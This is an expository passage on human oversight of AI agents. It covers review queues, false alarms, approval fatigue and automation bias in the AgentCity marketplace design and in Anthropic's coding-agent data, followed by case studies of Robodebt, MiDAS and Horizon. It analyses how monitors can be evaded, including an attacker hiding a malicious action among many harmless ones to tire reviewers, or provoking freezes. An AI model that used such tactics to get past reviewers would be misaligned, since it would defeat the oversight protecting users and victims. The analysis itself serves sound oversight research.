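Even a well-run private system has authority only over its members. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to the marketplace's rules and can't penalize the robot's owner by withholding future business. The marketplace could choose to pay such victims from its insurance pool, but a pedestrian it refused to pay would have to seek compensation in court.

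## Workload, delay and routine approval among human reviewers

A panel that hears disputes for a busy marketplace has to decide them in reasonable time, whether or not a court enforces its decisions. AgentCity's simulated adjudicator answers as fast as its software runs, and its decisions don't become less careful as cases accumulate. Human reviewers fall behind, get tired and approve whatever the software recommends.

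### How a backlog forms

Imagine one reviewer who needs ten minutes for an alert on average, and so can handle six an hour. Some alerts take two minutes and others half an hour, and they arrive at random. The simplest standard model of such a queue assumes that both the gaps between arrivals and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. If λ alerts arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the chance that a case takes more than t hours from arrival to decision is:

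P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The average time is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 61% |

At five alerts an hour, the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time but cannot use that time to handle later bursts of alerts. At six or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

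AgentCity sends people the outputs that software cannot check, and by default gives them one hour to decide. If they miss the deadline, the case goes to a backup group. If that group is also late, the task counts as failed and the system can give it to someone else. An agent that did good work could therefore lose the job because the reviewers were busy. Ruan and Zhang set no such deadline for reviewing a freeze, so a frozen task stays frozen until the panel decides.

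Adding reviewers greatly reduces delay if they divide the cases. If three people split five alerts an hour, the share of cases that take over an hour would fall from 37% to about 0.3%. But if all three judge every case, as in the earlier example where a majority of three was right 94% of the time, decisions are more accurate but no faster.

Putting urgent cases first delays the rest. AgentCity always moves its most serious class of alert to the front of the queue. Ruan and Zhang admit that if these alerts arrive faster than the panel can handle them, the others will never be heard and the whole system could freeze. Less serious cases start to pile up well before that point. If four urgent and three ordinary alerts arrive each hour, a reviewer who can handle six keeps up with the urgent ones, but the backlog of ordinary ones grows by one every hour. Ruan and Zhang suggest capping the queue,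 slowing down new work and adding reviewers, but say these measures reduce the risk without removing it.

Content moderators have faced the same choice for years. *QUEST* (2021) simulated moderation queues to compare strict ranking with a system that picks the next queue at random, weighted towards the more important ones. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, and the weighted random system did better when there were more of them. AgentCity's rule is therefore defensible for a short-staffed panel, but a panel with time to spare should probably drop it.

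Alerts also tend to come in bursts, which the model above ignores. The main AgentCity experiment includes a shock to the simulated economy, and Ruan and Zhang expect that their adjudicator, which never tires, will most overstate what people could do in the 30 rounds after the shock. Their planned check against three people will measure how long reviewers take to handle a case, but it won't show how long a case would wait in a busy week unless alerts reach the reviewers at a realistic pace.

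### When most alerts are false

The number of alerts depends heavily on how often the monitor flags harmless actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low but produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

Suppose one action in a thousand is a violation, and a monitor detects 80% of violations but also flags 1% of permitted actions. Out of 100,000 actions, it would produce 80 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 7% of the alerts would be real. At ten minutes per alert, one reviewer would need 180 hours to check them all. AgentCity freezes an agent whose output is more than two standard deviations from its usual behaviour. That threshold alone would flag about 2.3% of ordinary outputs if the scores follow a bell curve. A second scoring program has to agree before the freeze, so the real rate should be lower, but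 Ruan and Zhang have not measured it yet.

A reviewer in this example sees about twelve false alarms for each real one, and soon has good reason to expect the next alert to be false. Repeated requests can wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". It can go on for a long time before anything goes visibly wrong.

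### How often people approve what agents ask for

Most of the data on routine approval comes from coding agents, because many ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of its coding agent developing "approval fatigue" and no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate at that time was 93%, according to company figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

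A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Other figures from Anthropic are better evidence of attention. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on what the agent should do next. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

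Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The company's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

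In this experiment, human testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This experiment is the closest comparison of people and software for this kind of work, but the company was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

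Users seem to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

According to the summary at jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users were still paying attention, but they had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This may suit people better, although the figures don't show how many problems they missed.

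### Deferring to a wrong recommendation

People can also fail by trusting a machine's opinion over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

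In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame to the staff who operate it. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit the evidence to public review.

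Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but a panel could still defer to software as much as it does to experts.

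*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A human reviewer is therefore most useful on cases that the software handles badly, such as the padded dataset.

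In AgentCity, deference and routine approval would lead to opposite errors. A reviewer who trusts the monitor will uphold its freezes and harm innocent owners, while one who has grown used to false alarms will clear them and harm the victims of real violations. Which habit develops probably depends on how the screen presents the case and which decision takes less effort.

### AgentCity's monitor for routine approval

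Ruan and Zhang anticipate lazy or corrupt panel members. In their design, software raises an alert about anyone who approves more than 95% of cases within 30 days, or more than 20 in a row. After two alerts about the same person, it freezes the whole system, and all the panel members without alerts must sign before the freeze ends. If they haven't resolved the freeze after 72 hours, the system lets running tasks finish but starts no new missions.

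One estimate gives an honest member who approves 85% of cases a 3.9% chance of triggering a false alert in 30 days. That figure is 0.85²⁰, the chance that one particular block of 20 decisions contains only approvals, but a run can start at almost any point. Over 200 independent decisions, the chance of at least one run of more than 20 approvals is about 64%. At six cases an hour, a full-time reviewer makes 200 decisions in about a week.

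False freezes are likely to be more common than the paper estimates. Its text puts the chance at up to 0.15% per person, while its table gives 0.001%. The first figure treats the two alerts that lead to a freeze as independent, but after 21 approvals in a row, an honest member has an 85% chance of approving the next case. The published code does not define how it counts alerts, but if each further approval in the same run adds one, most first alerts would lead directly to a freeze.

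Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the error rate depends strongly on how often honest members approve, and want to set the thresholds from pilot data. That rate could be far from 85%, as the false-alarm example shows. If only 7% of alerts are real, a perfect reviewer clears 93% of them and, over 200 decisions, has about a 99% chance of clearing more than 20 in a row. The monitor would then penalise the reviewer for being accurate.

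The monitor would also miss a careless member who knew the rule. A member who rejects every fifteenth case and approves the rest, without reading any of them, has an approval rate of 93% and no long runs, so the monitor raises no alert. Every fifteenth owner may then lose a deposit for no reason.

Planted cases would be a better test. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A marketplace could add invented alerts with known answers to the panel's queue. Ten planted violations would almost always distinguish a member who catches 85% of violations from one who catches 15%. The members would have to be unable to recognise the planted cases, and the decisions would have to do no harm to real owners.

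### Approvals that go out of date

Delay can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 by itself. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior person's approval. The first approval was valid when given, but the payment should no longer rely on it.

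One system records the facts behind each approval and rechecks them just before the action takes effect. A test on 42 scripted cases compared it with a system that never rechecked approvals. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 had a harmful effect without rechecking and one did with rechecking. That action was valid when the system sent it, but the facts changed before it took effect.

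Rechecking also increased the number of proposed actions escalated to people from 5 to 14 out of 43. With the same proportional increase, a reviewer who had been receiving two alerts an hour would receive 5.6. In the queue described earlier, the share of cases that take over an hour would rise from 2% to 67%. The facts would have more time to change again during the longer wait, so some of the new approvals would also go out of date.

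Both results need some caution. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and deliberately chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything, and at least two of them have addresses at the company runctrl.ai. They say a simpler check at the moment of payment could catch many of the same changes. Escalations might rise less in ordinary business, because 27 of the 42 cases contained a planned failure. Bhadane and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' workload.

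The amount of rechecking depends on which changes trigger it. In a stress test with dozens of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as important repeated its decision 74 times, while the version that tracked only the relevant facts never needed to repeat its decision. But someone has to list those facts in advance, and if one is missing, an outdated approval would stay in force.

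A simulation whose adjudicator answers instantly leaves almost no time for any of this to happen. To study it, researchers would have to add realistic delays and let the facts change during them.

### Sending people fewer cases

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends raising the risk score that a case needs for human review as the backlog grows. The software then decides medium-risk cases, and people reach the dangerous ones sooner. This makes review less consistent, because a supplier's sale that would get human review when the backlog is small might not get it when the backlog is large.

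Reviewing fewer cases may be safer overall. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 cases perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest, because routine cases then did less to wear down the reviewer's reliability.

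Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he built into the model, and he had no data from real reviewers. The reviewer in his model also never takes a break. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, which supports the general idea, but they started at about 17% rather than 100%. Sending fewer requests to people who start that low would not make them reliable.

An attacker can cause reviewer fatigue on purpose. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious one gets past the reviewer about 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. A supplier could try this by having its other agents behave oddly but harmlessly on the day it sells a padded dataset. Raising the threshold for human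 review during a backlog would help such a supplier, because its sale might then skip review altogether. AgentCity has a related weakness. Repeated freezes within 20 minutes stop an entire mission, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an attacker could provoke these freezes.

A system can also start with close review and reduce it in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

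This keeps the physician's workload manageable and puts the most careful review where people know least about the system. But the first stage can't establish that the error rate is very low. If a physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 6% if the physician notices only half of the errors. Planted errors would help here too, by showing whether a run of approvals means that the AI is reliable or that the physician has stopped checking.

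### Would a rule do better than a tired reviewer?

If reviewers catch only one dangerous command in seven, an owner could reasonably prefer to trust software. Anthropic's evidence shows that having a person click to approve a request does not by itself make an agent safe. It is weaker evidence for a fixed rule like AgentCity's, because auto mode uses an AI classifier that considers the context of each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

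The company's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

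Any comparison between a fixed rule and a human reviewer also depends on how much time and information the reviewer has. The decisions of someone who interrupts their own work to approve the fiftieth command of the day are a poor guide to how well a panel member would decide with an hour, a case file and statements from both owners. But a marketplace that can't give its panel members that hour shouldn't claim they are as accurate as reviewers who have it.

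To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same disputes to a fixed rule, to people working alone, and to people who see the rule's decision first. The disputes would include planted violations and innocent agents, so that the study measures wrongful penalties as well as missed violations. Some disputes would depend on a fact that the rule doesn't record, about as often as in a real market. People would work full shifts, alerts would arrive at a realistic pace, and both owners could explain themselves.

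It would take roughly 900 disputes each to distinguish a reviewer who is right 85% of the time from a rule that is right 80% of the time, if they judged separate sets. AgentCity's planned check uses only 50 alerts, which is far too few. The check would also end at the point where Anthropic's testers had reached their lowest catch rate, so it could not show how a panel performs over the rest of the day.

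The researchers should repeat the comparison at several workloads, since the result may change. Human reviewers might do better than the rule at three alerts an hour but worse at five. A marketplace could then work out how many reviewers it needs for human judgment to be worth having, and what employing them would cost.

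## Automated penalties on real people: Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon

Public bodies have used software to decide that people owed them money, and hundreds of thousands of those people paid. Australia used its Robodebt scheme to raise welfare debts against people, Michigan used its MiDAS system to decide who had committed unemployment fraud, and the British Post Office used accounts from its Horizon system to prosecute branch managers. None of these systems was an AI agent or judged one, and a federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

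In AgentCity, as in these cases, software produces a finding against someone who then has to disprove it. But an agent's owner is usually a business that chose its marketplace and accepted the rules, whereas someone who has lost a job can't pick another welfare agency.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. To find people who had under-reported their earnings, the Department of Human Services compared their reports with tax office data. Staff used to check about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). From 2015, software did the comparison, dividing each person's income for the year evenly between the 26 fortnights.

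If the average was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest. While out of work, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

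| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings reported to the agency | None needed, as she claims no benefit | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Her bill for 13 fortnights comes to $5,850, although she reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed the same benefit and hid the earnings would have the same annual income and get the same bill. No rule based only on annual income and the reports can distinguish between the two people.

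Averaging is accurate for anyone whose pay never changes, so the method would have scored perfectly in a test on simulated workers with steady wages. But people who claim benefits for part of a year have often just lost or found work, so their pay changes, and the method was badly biased, though free of noise, in the sense used earlier.

The scheme ran until November 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Some people repaid in instalments, and the government took money from others' tax refunds, bank accounts or later benefits.

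### Who objected to Robodebt

Many people noticed the problem. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts could be wrong. The proposal sent to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income.

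The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. That gave officials a target, and money collected from people who owed nothing would count toward it as much as repayments of real debts.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also heard individual appeals. It ruled many times that an average could not establish a debt, but the government kept the scheme going. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, later recommended that the welfare agency tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions. Without publication, a person who received a debt notice had little chance of learning that others had successfully challenged the same calculation.

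Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who later analysed the data for the inquiry, warned about averaging in 2017. He recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme that same year and found it consistent with the law. This human review was independent, but it relied on what officials said. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. It ended as a class action began, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

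The public paid most of the cost of the failure. In a first settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The inquiry then uncovered documents the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, SBS reports. Most of those who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The court expects the last assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

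Individual officials have faced much less. The inquiry referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Ombudsman, and the other had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The inquiry had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

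### Unanswered questionnaires in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide that people had lied, a more serious accusation than Robodebt's. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process in detail.

The software looked for discrepancies between what employers reported and what claimants had said. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. Failing to reply counted as intentional fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The agency called these rules logic trees, and none of them could establish what a claimant had intended.

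After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The following year the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she didn't answer it. In May 2015 it demanded $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. She admitted in sworn testimony before trial that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters unread because she was no longer claiming. That was careless, but it is little evidence of whether she had lied two years earlier.

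An earlier consultant's report had recommended that examiners review the software's decisions, but they would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. This would have added to the automation bias discussed earlier by making it easier to agree. The consultant also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh.

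### Michigan's review of its own decisions

Between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015, MiDAS could decide a fraud case without human involvement, according to Government Technology, though some cases also went to staff. After that date, only trained staff could make a finding of fraud.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first state review found 93% of the automated findings it examined were wrong. The complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* gives the number reviewed as 22,427. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a fuller count that August. The agency had re-examined 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589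 that the computer had passed to an investigator.

These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but they didn't owe the penalty. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

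The drop from 85% to 44% suggests that human involvement helped. It doesn't show how much, because the two groups of cases may have differed and some investigators probably did more than others. But 44% is still not a good result. The District Court found that staff could make fraud findings from the same logic trees as the software, and staff who faithfully followed a bad rule in those trees would repeat its mistakes.

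An interim count of the cases with staff involvement shows one way this happened. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and so assumed that they were working in the weeks when they claimed benefits (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Robodebt made the same error over a longer period, but in these cases staff took part in the decision.

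The agency could not always tell whether a person had taken part in a decision. Its witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log labeled each step "batch", the term for automatic changes. The steps took place within seconds of each other, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. A marketplace that promises human judgment would need to record who decided each case and what they looked at.

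### How the Michigan error came to light

The agency had warnings well before it published any error rate. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The court could not establish which director had received his advice. Staff eventually told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015. In November the US Department of Labor formally found that those decisions had broken federal rules.

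Appeals were another warning. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). When judges heard fraud cases, they upheld only 8% of the findings, according to the state auditor's work reported in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 8% figure alone could not establish the error rate for everyone, but it was low enough to justify stopping the system and checking.

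However, few people got that far. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, about 7% of the total. Even a perfect appeal judge would not have changed the other 93%, which stood until the agency reopened them.

Courts took much longer to settle who should pay. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, and did not declare its finding "null and void" until September. He became the lead claimant in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

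A separate claim against two of the agency's supervisors failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law. Taxpayers paid for the mistakes, as they did in Australia.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Unlike Michigan's automatic process, the Horizon cases had human judges, lawyers and, in contested criminal trials, a jury. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and if Horizon showed more money than the till contained, the Post Office required them to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

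Horizon's faults were intermittent, unlike those of a rule that makes the same mistake every time, but the courts treated the system consistently. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

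A defendant can rebut this presumption by producing evidence of a fault, after which the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. This seems fair for a speed camera or a set of scales, but sub-postmasters were poorly placed to get such evidence, because each could see only one branch's figures while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had rung the Post Office helpline dozens of times to report that the figures were wrong. He represented himself in the High Court, where the judge concluded in January 2007 that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton was left with a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

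Seema Misra had lawyers and a computer expert when she stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly complained that they had not received the records they needed, but the trial went ahead and the jury convicted her. She went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a fault that caused mismatches in branch accounts, then known to affect about 40 branches. Their note, which Misra's lawyers never saw, warned that publicity could affect current court cases.

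Many other defendants never challenged the software's reliability in court. Jo Hamilton, accused of stealing £36,000, pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge. Pleading guilty can be safer for an innocent person who can't explain a shortfall and expects the court to trust the computer's records.

As with the false alarms discussed earlier, a system can be very reliable overall and still produce poor evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 30, almost a third of the shortfalls are false, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of software faults. A judge who starts from the 99.99% figure will convict innocent people.

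### How the Horizon convictions fell

By 2013 the Post Office had good reason to doubt its past prosecutions. Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm it had hired, reported that two acknowledged defects in Horizon had affected 76 branches. Simon Clarke, a barrister, then advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not receive that advice until 2020.

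Fujitsu's records came before a judge only after about 550 people, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, brought a civil case. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Human judges had also heard the earlier cases and believed the system, but Fraser had technical experts on both sides and access to the error logs. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's and Hamilton's, and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

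Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation to over 7,000 people. Police had interviewed suspects by then but charged nobody.

The 2024 statute left the presumption in place. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing it for software-generated material, excluding routine items such as text messages and digital photographs. Ending the presumption would still require legislation or a ruling by a higher court. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall suggested a practical replacement, under which anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, error logs and any audits.

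AgentCity's reviewers could face the same difficulty as Castleton's judge. They would work from a sealed record of an agent's actions, and the seal shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. If the monitoring software recorded something wrongly, the seal would not reveal the error. An owner who disputes an alert would need access to the software's fault history, and the panel would need someone able to interpret it.

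### Were bad rules and weak appeals to blame?

A fair objection is that determinism caused none of this. A fixed rule that used actual payslips would never have given the shop worker a debt, and a human official who averaged her income would have been as wrong as the software. In Michigan, people using the agency's rules also made mistakes, and better notices and longer deadlines would have spared many claimants the penalties.

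The fixed rule also made part of the repair easier. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging could not establish a debt, it could identify the debts that rested on averaging and cancel them together. If thousands of officials had each made different, unexplained errors, someone would have had to reopen every file.

This correctly explains what caused the errors, but it is less convincing about why they grew so large. At 20,000 files a year, the old manual process would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Officials working by hand might also have disagreed about averaging, which could have prompted someone to ask which of them was right, whereas software that makes the same mistake in every file produces no disagreement to investigate.

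Government lawyers, tribunal members, Michigan's own staff and hundreds of sub-postmasters all saw that something was wrong, but consistency hid the scale of the errors. Each complaint looked like an isolated case, and the totals included everyone who had given up or never replied as if they had been guilty. AgentCity's recovery rate has a similar weakness, since a task can resume after a wrong decision as easily as after a right one. The marketplace would need to count unanswered allegations separately and track how often owners who contest a decision win.

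A small random check is enough to detect error rates this high. If 85% of decisions are wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is less than one in a hundred million. Even at Michigan's 44% error rate, it is about 0.3%. AgentCity's planned check of 50 alerts would be more than enough. But the checker has to look beyond the original record, for example by asking for payslips or telephoning the person who never replied. An auditor who received only the averaged income and the shop worker's reports would have confirmed her debt.
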